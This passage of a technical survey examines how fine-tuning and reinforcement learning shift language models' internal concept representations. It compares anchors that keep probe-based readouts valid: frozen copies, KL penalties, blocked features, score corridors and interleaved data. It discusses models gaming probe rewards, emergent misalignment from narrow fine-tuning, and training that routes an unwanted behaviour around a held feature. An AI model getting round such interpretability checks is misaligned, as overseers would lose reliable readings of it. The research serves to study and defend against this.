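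They also varied how much of the training data came from the agent's own policy instead of random actions. With more data from the policy, agents trained on prediction adapted less well when the connections between positions changed. An agent that has learned where the reward is takes the same few routes, so its model learns less about the rest of the grid.

The effects can be much worse in language-model agents. In the RWML experiments on ALFWorld, 43.2% of the base model's actions were invalid, and the method discarded most of the easiest examples before training. The final score was 32.6 with this filtering and 2.9 without it. When the data came from a script that made no invalid moves, removing the filter no longer caused a large drop. The prediction objective was the same in both cases, and the difference came from the behaviour that produced the data.

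Developers can prevent the policy from changing the world model's training data by fixing that data in advance. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduces Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded experience. But the world model then can't learn from situations that only the new policy reaches, where its predictions are most likely to be wrong.

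### Reading the concept from a frozen copy

A developer can also keep the reward away from a concept representation by reading it in a different model, as Prasad and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, did in their experiment on false claims. One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates which are false. The model in training then has to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim, and a probe on the frozen copy grades the response. The reward is

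$$r(x,y) = q(x,y)\; g\big(h_0(x,y)\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the frozen copy's activity on the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $g$ is the probe. The factor $q$ is the copy's written judgment of whether the response is readable and on topic. The parameters $\theta$ of the model in training appear nowhere on the right-hand side. For any given text, its score never changes, so the model can earn more only by writing different text.

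| Arrangement | Reward gradient reaches the concept that the readout uses | Changed behaviour can alter that concept | The concept can improve through learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separated world model | No | Yes, unless the data are fixed | Yes |
| Frozen copy | No | No | No |

A frozen copy protects the readout most strongly, but it also makes the readout's initial errors permanent. If the probe classifies "thanks" as help, later experience can't correct the error, whereas further training of a world model might. Using the copy also means running a second model during training, and it doesn't protect the trained model's own version of the concept. In this respect, the copy is like any other fixed reward model that uses internal activations.

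Prasad and colleagues checked whether their model had learned to game the score, and their results make crude gaming unlikely. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it wasn't gaming the score by making fewer claims. Its benchmark results stayed close to the original model's, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison, another language model preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

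The amount of pressure is harder to judge. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting corrections while the model wrote its answer contributed 35 points, because the model became more careful afterwards, and resolving individual errors contributed 13. On average, the trained model's token probabilities differed from the original model's by 10–20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones. This suggests a targeted change, though the figure varied a lot between runs.

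The team also used the probes that detect false claims on the trained model's own activations. Training had never rewarded or penalized the probes' scores. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. These figures can't show how much the representation drifted, because the team changed how it selected claims at the same time and gave no matching figures for the original model.

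Goodfire's essay says that the method has continued to work over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe still works on the trained model. It also lists changes in the meaning of a model's components during training as an open problem for interpretability tools. A frozen copy offers a simple way to study that problem, because it can be run on the same text as the trained model at every checkpoint. Any growing difference between the probe's scores on the two models must then come from changes inside the trained model. Prasad and colleagues compared the two sources of activations only at the end of training, and only by how well each selected answers, so they would have missed a shift in scores that left the ranking intact.

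## Measurements of concept representations before and after fine-tuning

Most studies that compare a language model's activations before and after fine-tuning train the model on tasks unrelated to the concepts they measure. The drift they show is therefore a side effect of that training, and some also show how much a KL penalty reduces it.

### How far the representations move

Elcock and colleagues measured seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. They took four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them on mathematics problems and on programming tasks, using either SFT on reference solutions or RLVR. For each concept, they chose the layer that best separated positive from negative examples, then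 compared the distance between the means of the two groups before and after training.

SFT shrank this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but barely changed it for stereotyping and coordination. RLVR left the distances close to where they started. Behaviour also changed more under SFT, with scores moving by an average of 4.96 percentage points across 60 combinations of model and behavioural measure, compared with 1.53 under RLVR. With a margin of 5 points, 18 of the 60 combinations counted as shifted in a statistical test under SFT and 3 under RLVR, all of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The SFT changes were improvements about as often as losses.

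In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured representations more broadly, without choosing a particular concept. They gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original model and to fine-tuned ones, and compared which paragraphs had similar activations in each. A score of 1 means that the two models have the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs. Models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

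In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what RL does change. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to a feature that people can recognize. They trained one autoencoder per layer on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints together, so that each feature had the same direction in every checkpoint.

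The paper's main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 600 steps on mathematics. The overlap between its active features and the base model's fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716, which the paper describes as about 28% turnover. Overlap here is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, so a replaced feature counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. If both models have the same number of active features, an overlap of 0.716 means that about 83% of the original features are still active.

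The largest change in any feature's average activation grew with depth, from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The last figure conflicts with another part of the paper, which lists changes as large as 0.81 for single features at layer 27, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute sizes. The features that became more active mostly mark formatting and the steps of a solution, such as arithmetic operators and paragraph breaks. Some of the features that became less active respond to the objects and units in a problem.

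This favours placing a readout in the middle layers rather than the last ones, but the evidence is limited. The autoencoder leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it would miss changes in that half. The layer-by-layer comparison covers one small model trained on mathematics.

### The model's own samples and the KL penalty

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could each explain the smaller drift. The model learns from answers it has just sampled, and the objective often includes a KL penalty. Elcock and colleagues' RLVR runs had both, so their comparison with SFT can't separate the two. The KL weight was 0.005. The penalty was in the loss, where the plain log-ratio would have had no average effect, but they used a different estimate:

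$$s - 1 - \log s, \qquad s = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

Here $s$ compares the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The gradient of this expression, averaged over tokens from the current model, equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, so the term pulls the current model back toward the reference model. Its effect resembles that of a prediction loss on the reference model's next tokens.

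Each setting had only one run. The RLVR runs also used learning rates two to four times lower than the SFT runs and fewer than half as many steps, and any of these differences could have reduced the drift.

Elcock and colleagues tested the KL penalty itself in SFT. They added the penalty at every position of the reference solutions and varied its weight on two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The table covers 112 behavioural measurements, classed with the same 5-point margin. The rest were indeterminate.

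| KL weight in SFT | Average change in points | Shifted | Equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The largest penalty weight halved the drift, and the smallest made little difference. In the activations of Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the distance between the refusal groups was 0.87 of its original value at a weight of 0.05 and 0.92 at higher weights. The penalty on output probabilities seems to have preserved some internal structure, though this evidence covers one concept in one model, and both figures come from runs with a penalty. The penalty also reversed some improvements that SFT had made.

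Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their RL runs on language models, yet the similarity score was 0.94. The overall arrangement of representations in these runs therefore stayed largely intact without an explicit anchor.

To find out what protected the RL models from forgetting, the researchers compared four training methods on science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples: GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and a method that learned only from correct samples. The other two used fixed answers, one with incorrect answers as negative examples and one without. Both methods that used the model's own samples forgot less and moved a smaller KL distance from the base model at the same accuracy. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

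They explain this with a result about rewards of 0 or 1. Of all the distributions that always give a correct answer, the one closest to the base model is the base model restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the base model's chance of being correct. If that chance is 20%, the divergence is 1.6 nats. If SFT instead teaches the model to always write one solution that had a probability of 0.001 under the base model, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

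Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a policy gradient converges to the closest successful policy. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet one of these conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee how a real model will behave.

As $\beta$ falls to zero, the optimum under a KL penalty approaches the same restricted distribution. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. A penalty this weak hardly changes how often the ideal model is correct, so removing it should make little difference.

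In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) to GRPO without one. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks. The two methods gave similar results, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method that doesn't score answers relative to one another.

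| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

SFT lost far more than GRPO, even on arithmetic, where it also gained less than half as much. The SFT answers in the table came from a larger Llama model, but SFT still caused severe forgetting when Chen and colleagues instead used correct answers sampled once from the initial model. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the data) mostly prevented this in the two Qwen models they tested.

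The failure of a single round of sampling complicates the explanation based on KL distance, because correct answers sampled from the initial model follow the distribution closest to it among those that produce only correct answers. One possible reason for the forgetting is that a fixed set contains only a few answers to each question, which the model can memorize. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in these runs, but the model then didn't reach the same accuracy, even with more epochs.

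Shenfeld and colleagues got a different result in a small image classifier. They found the distribution closest to the original model's that solved the task, and supervised training on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than RL. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this classifier, and 71% in their language models. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship doesn't always hold in their experiments.

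Chen and colleagues' own explanation depends on whether the model can keep old and new behaviour separate. They simulated a model first as one bell curve and then as a mixture of two, with one component for prior knowledge and one for the new task. With a single curve, the model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour under the loss that corresponds to SFT, and 0.70 under the loss that corresponds to RL. With two curves, the RL loss moved the new component and left the old one largely in place, while the model lost 0.12 of its overlap under the SFT loss. They argue that language models are more like the mixture.

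Most of the protection for accuracy in these experiments came from repeatedly sampling the model's own answers, and a weak KL penalty added little. There is less evidence about representations. Shenfeld and colleagues show that RL can preserve them well without a penalty, and Elcock and colleagues show that a stronger penalty helps when the training answers don't come from the model itself. None of these studies measured activations while varying both the source of the answers and the KL weight.

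The protection that sampling provides may also weaken when the reward is a readout's score. A pass-or-fail reward treats all correct answers alike, so the model can stay close to the base by favouring the ones it already produces. A readout ranks answers, so training can keep pushing the model toward rarer ones. If the model learned to write only answers that score in the top millionth of the base model's samples, its divergence from the base would be at least 13.8 nats, compared with 1.6 in the example above. A KL penalty could matter much more in that case than it did in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The studies in this section don't test this, because none of them used a concept readout as the reward.

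### When the information stays but the readout fails

Neither the distance between group means nor the similarity score for Wikipedia paragraphs can show whether a readout still tracks its concept. If training applied the same rotation to all of a layer's activations, both measures would indicate perfect preservation, even though a frozen readout might no longer track the concept at all.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compares the direction that separates reasoning from factual recall before and after reinforcement learning. Nabi used 200 questions that call for reasoning, mostly of the kind found in mathematics benchmarks, and 200 that call for recalling a fact, with the two groups matched by length. In the base model, Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated the groups almost perfectly. He then found the corresponding direction in a public version of the model that someone else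 had trained with GRPO. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. A probe fitted to the trained model still separated the groups with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00.

The distinction was therefore as easy to read as before, but along a different direction. This alone doesn't show that the old readout would have failed. Suppose the activations in each group spread equally in all directions, and the trained model's group means are 4 standard deviations apart. We calculate that a refitted readout would then rank 99.8% of pairs correctly and the old readout 90%. If the means were 8 standard deviations apart, the old readout would still rank 99.5% correctly. Both cases are consistent with a refitted score of 1.00, so testing whether the old readout still works requires measuring its accuracy on the trained model without refitting,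 including at its original cutoff.

The direction may also encode something other than reasoning. A classifier that used only the words in each question reached an area under the curve of 0.99, so differences in vocabulary could explain most of the separation. Training might change a direction for vocabulary but not one for reasoning, or the reverse.

The change was also surprisingly large. At the final layer, the average cosine between the two models' activations on the same question was only 0.49, while the RL-trained models that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* set aside had cosines of at least 0.9998. Different training could explain part of this gap, and so could a different starting point. If the public model began from another version of Qwen3-0.6B, some of the rotation happened before GRPO. Since Nabi compared only one trained model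 and didn't vary its KL weight, the result can't show whether an anchor would have kept the direction in place.

A robotics experiment shows a similar failure with replay as the anchor. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, on a sequence of tasks. They used demonstrations rather than rewards. After the first task, each training batch was half examples from the new task and half stored examples from earlier tasks.

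After the model learned later tasks, its average success rate on earlier tasks in the original scenes fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, and it rose slightly in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers then tested the same tasks with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting or arrangement of objects. With these changes, the average success rate fell by between 16 and 48 points, often after the model had learned only one or two more tasks.

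They also fitted linear probes to predict the position of the robot's hand, or of the object it was moving, from the activations. Probes fitted on the original scenes did badly on the altered ones. For the object's position, their typical prediction was worse than always guessing the average. Probes fitted on the altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy, so the activations still contained the positions, but in a form that the original probes couldn't decode.

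Behaviour collapsed on the altered scenes even though the information was still there. The probe results compare two kinds of scene at the same checkpoint, and the original probes did worst at nearly every checkpoint, so these results don't establish how much of the mismatch the later training caused.

The behavioural result matters more for anchors, because the scenes on which replay preserved success were the original ones, and all the stored examples came from those scenes. Similarly, if a developer computes an anchor on text that resembles the training prompts, the "being helped" readout could stay accurate on such text but fail on unfamiliar stories. Testing the readout on the anchor's own data would not reveal this failure.

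### Whether drift stops and the model still uses its features

Elcock and colleagues found strong correlations between changes in the separation of a concept's groups and changes in the matching behaviour, with absolute values from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. The separation is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlations don't show that the model still uses the representation in the same way, because the same training changes both quantities and they could move together without one causing the other. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so an increase in separation can accompany more or less of a behaviour depending on the concept.

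Some behaviours partly recovered late in SFT even though the representations kept moving away from their original state. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates disturb many shared features, and that later updates are more specific to the task, which lets some behaviours return. Other behaviours never recovered. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, instruction following had dropped by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they tested and by 11.8 at the last.

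Activation change also predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier. It explained 52% or 55% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the distance measure, compared with 96% for KL divergence. A model's activations can therefore change a lot without much loss of accuracy, so a developer who relies on a readout can't tell from benchmark scores whether the readout still works.

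The evidence on whether drift levels off is weak for both SFT and RL. In SFT without a penalty, drift did not level off. The KL sweep compares models after the same amount of training, so it can't show whether drift has stopped or only slowed. In Du and colleagues' RL experiments, about 86% of the growth in the amplified features came in the first 50 steps. The accuracy of their main run also plateaued, but they traced this to a learning rate that shrank on a fixed schedule. When they continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy rose again. They don't state a KL weight, so the early slowdown in feature growth isn't evidence for an anchor.

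Du and colleagues come closest to testing whether the model uses the features, because they intervened on them. When they added to the base model the directions that RL had amplified, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after RL. Accuracy under a strict grader, which requires both the right answer and the right format, rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. These directions could therefore already produce the required format in the base model, and RL mainly made the model activate them more.

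They also identified a set of features that the RL model needs for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%, while removing formatting features changed accuracy by less than 1 point. This shows that the trained model uses the arithmetic features, but not that their role stayed the same, which would require removing them from the base model too.

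The RL model kept the arithmetic features active throughout an answer, whereas in the base model their activation faded as the answer went on, which suggests that their role did change. Forcing them to stay active in the base model recovered only 6 points of accuracy, compared with a gain of about 34 from RL, so the trained model must also use them differently or have changed in other ways. Du and colleagues measured feature drift at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, so their measurement would miss a change in how long a feature stays active during the answer.

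## Penalties placed on features or on a single concept direction

KL penalties and prediction losses act on a model's outputs and protect its internal features only indirectly. Developers can instead penalize changes to the features themselves, or to a single score that represents a concept. A penalty on a single score leaves the rest of the model free to learn, but the developer has to know in advance what to preserve.

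| Anchor | What it holds near the original model | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | All activations at chosen layers | A copy of the original model, and inputs on which to compare the two |
| Blocked features | A few features, each in one direction | A feature dictionary, and a model in which the unwanted change has already happened |
| Corridor | One score | Questions with labelled answers, and prompts that bring out the trait |

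Most of the experiments with these anchors use SFT and try to stop an unwanted trait from growing. None rewards a concept readout, but they show what happens when training pushes a model to change and a penalty restricts part of that change.

### Distance from the original features

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) studied what they call concept forgetting, in which fine-tuning on one task damages a pretrained model's ability to recognize concepts outside that task. They found less forgetting with L2SP, which keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. Their own method, LDIFS, instead penalizes changes in the features, measured as the distance between current and original activations at evenly spaced points in the network. They acknowledged that LDIFS also preserves any undesirable behaviour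 the original model had, and left language models to future work.

The effect of a feature penalty also depends on its reference. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) examines the connections between representation, collapse and trust issues in PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that discourages each update from moving the policy far from the one that collected the latest data. A feature penalty in PPO could use either that recent policy or the original model as its reference. In the force calculation, drift from a fixed reference settles at $g/(\lambda k)$. If the reference moves with the model, the penalty restarts from zero at every update and a constant push produces the same small step each time, so the penalty slows drift but never stops it.

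Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested LDIFS on language models. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow fine-tuning in which a model trained on, say, code with hidden security flaws starts giving harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four narrow datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Another language model then judged its answers to 24 general questions.

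Averaged over the four datasets, 18.8% of the general answers were misaligned both without an anchor and with LDIFS at every fifth layer and a weight of 1. Smaller weights, down to 0.01, made no difference either. A large enough weight must have some effect, because it would stop the penalized activations from moving. The lack of any trend over a hundredfold range suggests that even the largest weight was too small. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out feature distance as an anchor.

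### Blocking twenty features

A narrower penalty requires finding out which features matter. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this for emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. Their search had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, and listed the features whose average activation had changed most.
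2. They pushed each listed feature in the original model the way fine-tuning had moved it, to see whether misaligned answers appeared. They also pushed it the opposite way in the misaligned copy, to see whether the answers improved.
3. They ranked the features that passed by how much they could change behaviour before the text became incoherent, and kept 20.

The search can find a feature without anyone naming the concept it encodes, but it needs a model that already shows the failure, so it can't find features for failures that nobody has produced yet.

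The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again with an added loss:

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\big(0,\, f_k - f_k^0\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\big(0,\, f_k^0 - f_k\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $f_k^0$ is its activation in the frozen original on the same token. $K^+$ contains the features whose activation rose in the misaligned copy, and $K^-$ contains those whose activation fell. The loss is zero unless a feature's activation moves in the direction associated with misalignment. The average covers the tokens of the training answers.

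The model was supposed to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. After one pass through the data without the penalty, 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers above layer 20 worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and coherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

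Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained on other kinds of bad advice or on insecure code. A penalty weight of 13,000 cut misalignment by a relative 93% on average across six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by a relative 4.1%.

Blocking 20 random features had no effect. Blocking the 20 whose activations had changed most, without first testing whether they affected behaviour, achieved only part of the reduction. Misalignment dropped sharply only once the researchers blocked about 13 of the selected features. A developer who protects a single direction may therefore miss much of the mechanism behind a behaviour, even when that direction does affect it.

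### A steady reading while the behaviour returns

Misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained longer, even at high penalty weights. At a weight of 3,000, about 32% of the answers to general questions were misaligned after two passes through the data. The blocking loss stayed near zero throughout.

They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, other features at layer 20 might have taken over, or the later layers might have learned to produce the behaviour without relying on layer 20.

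The last explanation is incomplete, because misalignment also returned when the researchers froze the later layers. In another test, they ran the original model alongside the misaligned one and copied the original's layer-20 activation into the misaligned model for every generated token. The misaligned answers disappeared even though the later layers kept their trained weights, so the behaviour depended on something already present at layer 20.

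The evidence that the features kept their meaning is weaker. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well, but this only tests its features in combination, so an individual feature could have acquired a different role.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu think other features at layer 20 most likely took over. In a new search, they compared the later model with the original and found features that could still induce or repair misalignment. These features had an average score of 14%, compared with 24% for the first set. Blocking 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower over long training. Blocking larger sets also tended to reduce learning of the intended task.

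The 20 blocked features may also have activated on the general questions. The loss covers only the training answers, which were all about finance, so a value near zero doesn't rule this out. Copying the whole layer-20 activation can't show whether this happened, because it replaces the blocked features along with all the others. Ruiz and colleagues' robots similarly failed on scenes that the replayed examples didn't cover.

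When a penalty holds one feature still, training can still increase an unwanted behaviour through another. Suppose the behaviour rises by 1 for each unit the first feature moves and by 0.5 for each unit the second moves, and that training pushes each feature in proportion to its effect. Without a penalty, the behaviour grows at a rate of $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. If a penalty holds the first feature completely still, the rate falls to 0.25. The behaviour still reaches any given level, but takes five times as long, and the first feature's reading stays at zero throughout.

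Keeping a concept's score stable therefore doesn't ensure that the model still uses the concept. A model trained with a penalty on changes in the "being helped" score could pass the tracking test but fail the use test if it came to predict gratitude from other features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison doesn't show how much influence the first 20 features kept, because it used the features' scores from the original search without remeasuring them in the later model.

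### A corridor around one score

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) penalises a single scalar in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The teacher receives a hidden instruction, for example to love owls, and then writes sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers can start to prefer owls, even after researchers filter out any visible trace of the instruction. This effect, called subliminal learning, can also transfer malicious behaviour.

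To measure the trait, the team wrote a fixed bank of questions and labelled each candidate answer as typical of the trait or neutral. They recorded the log-probability of every answer under several system prompts, some of which expressed the trait. From the differences, they calculated a fixed list of weights $w$. The student's drift is then

$$\hat{c}(\theta) = w^\top (\ell_\theta - \ell_0)$$

where $\ell_\theta$ lists the log-probabilities that the student gives to these answers, each divided by the answer's length, and $\ell_0$ lists the original model's. Training minimizes

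$$L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\Big[\max\big(0,\, \hat{c}(\theta) - \tau\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\, -\tau - \hat{c}(\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The score can move freely within a corridor from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. The half-width $\tau$ is one standard error, estimated from how much the questions differ in their contributions to the original model's score. In the main runs, $\lambda$ was 0.05, and the team updated the measurement every five training steps.

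Liu and colleagues calculate the score from output probabilities, not activations, although they call the corridor a probe-space penalty. Like a KL penalty, this kind of corridor therefore can't detect a rotation of activations that the next layer reverses, and it can't keep a frozen activation readout working. Because the score is a weighted sum, changes on different questions can also cancel out.

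The table shows the results for malicious behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each value is the mean of three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. Accuracy measures how well the student learned the number sequences.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 29.55% ± 2.44 | 0.9987 | |
| Corridor | 6.45% ± 5.25 | 0.9988 | 0.0 points |
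| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.06% ± 3.75 | 0.9636 | −3.5 points |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.87% ± 5.24 | 0.9111 | −8.8 points |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.57% ± 3.19 | 0.8755 | −12.3 points |

The corridor clearly reduced misalignment, but its advantage over the stronger KL penalties is in accuracy. Three runs are too few to rank it against them on misalignment. It differs from the KL penalty at weight 2 by 3.4 points (standard error about 4.3) and from the one at weight 5 by 2.9 points (standard error about 3.5).

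However, accuracy on number sequences is a questionable measure of how much a penalty harms the student's abilities. The sequences are not useful in themselves, and the student had learned them almost perfectly after ten passes through the data. A KL penalty discourages learning them because the original model didn't predict them, whereas the corridor doesn't measure them. A 12-point drop on this task doesn't imply an equal drop on useful ones. A fairer comparison would use a distillation task worth learning and also test abilities that the training data doesn't cover.

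The result does show that a KL penalty can't distinguish a wanted change from an unwanted one. Elcock and colleagues found the same when their penalty reversed some improvements along with the damage. The corridor can also lower accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it did so by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments, although only the owl preference had transferred substantially in the first place.

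Control experiments with owls show that the penalty is less specific than it looks. Liu and colleagues built one control score from shuffled animal labels and another from a random direction orthogonal to the owl score.

| What training constrained | Drift in the owl score | Answers naming owls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.32 | 15.4% |
| The owl score | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| A score from shuffled labels | 1.91 | 2.6% |
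| A random direction | 3.85 | 13.0% |

The shuffled score reduced the behaviour nearly as much as the correct one but allowed far more drift. Most of the reduction may come from constraining how the model answers questions about animals, whether or not the constrained score measures a preference for owls.

Most of the corridor's protection carried over to questions with new wording. With a corridor built on one set of questions, the drift on another set was 1.12, compared with 6.68 without a penalty. For some other animals, such as dogs, different question sets didn't give a consistent direction, so a developer would have to check for consistency before relying on a single set.

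The owl experiments provide little evidence about sustained pressure. In the force calculation, a constant push $g$ would move the score past the edge of the corridor and hold it at $\tau + g/(2\lambda)$, so raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.2 should shrink the overshoot twentyfold. In the experiments, average drift stayed within 0.04 of zero at every weight in that range, so very little push can have remained by the end. The student had nearly finished learning the sequences, which it could do without preferring owls. By contrast, a reward for a higher concept score would keep pushing up the score that the corridor limits.

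Liu and colleagues also tested a stricter method that corrects each parameter update. They calculate how far a proposed update would move the score and, if the result falls outside the corridor, make the smallest change to the update that brings the score back inside. All 30 runs ended inside the corridor. With this method, that one score no longer depends on a balance between push and pull, but training can still act through other pathways. Liu and colleagues list adaptive evasion and escape during longer training as unsolved.

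### Choosing data instead of a direction

Replay can target a trait without penalizing any feature. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the harmful training data, which they call interleaving. In a version they added later, they scored each candidate example by

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_0(d)}{L_0(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_0(d)$ is the aligned model's next-token loss on the answer in example $d$, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d)$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. High scores go to answers that misaligned models predict badly. Training on them raises the loss quickly if the model starts to become misaligned, so the selection gives the anchor more curvature in the direction that matters. The team also removed refusals, which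 otherwise dominated the ranking and made answers less coherent.

They compared these methods with KL penalties, LDIFS and preventive steering. For preventive steering, they found an "evil" direction by comparing activations under prompts that asked for evil answers with activations under prompts that asked for helpful ones. They added this direction to the activations during training and left it out afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change as much to produce it during training.

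The first three columns of results are averages over the four harmful datasets. Narrow misalignment is the share of answers within the trained subject that are harmful, which is the behavior the model was supposed to learn. The last column is the score on a separate arithmetic task in which plus and times swap meanings.

| Method | General misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow misalignment | Swapped arithmetic |
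|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0 |
| LDIFS, weight 1 | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9 |
| 5% random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5 |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1 |

Randomly chosen examples removed most of the general misalignment without reducing what the model learned from the harmful data. Selecting the examples instead roughly halved the remaining misalignment and improved coherence. Each entry in the original comparison comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

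The same methods also performed best in later tests on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but interleaving selected examples at a 5% share left 4.5% of general answers misaligned, compared with 30.3% without an anchor. Raising the share to 50% reduced this to 0.3%. When the interleaved answers came from the original model, a 5% share left 5.1% misaligned but reduced incoherent answers from 7.7% to 1.8%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's own samples cause less damage, though here the samples are the anchor rather than the new task.

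The complete failure of the KL penalty on swapped arithmetic is surprising at a weight of 0.1. If the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1%, we calculate that minimizing the sum of next-token loss and a KL penalty of that weight would raise it to about 97%. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its weight implies, for example because of how the program averages over tokens, or the run may have been too short. On question answering in Faroese, which the original model handled very badly, the KL penalty did not hurt the score, which was 44.6 compared with 41.6 for SFT alone. Whether a KL penalty prevents learning therefore depends on more than how unfamiliar the task is.

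In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison across six domains, blocking features gave a better balance between limiting general misalignment and learning the trained task than KL penalties or preventive steering did. They didn't test interleaving, so it isn't clear which of the two more successful approaches, blocking features or interleaving, works better.

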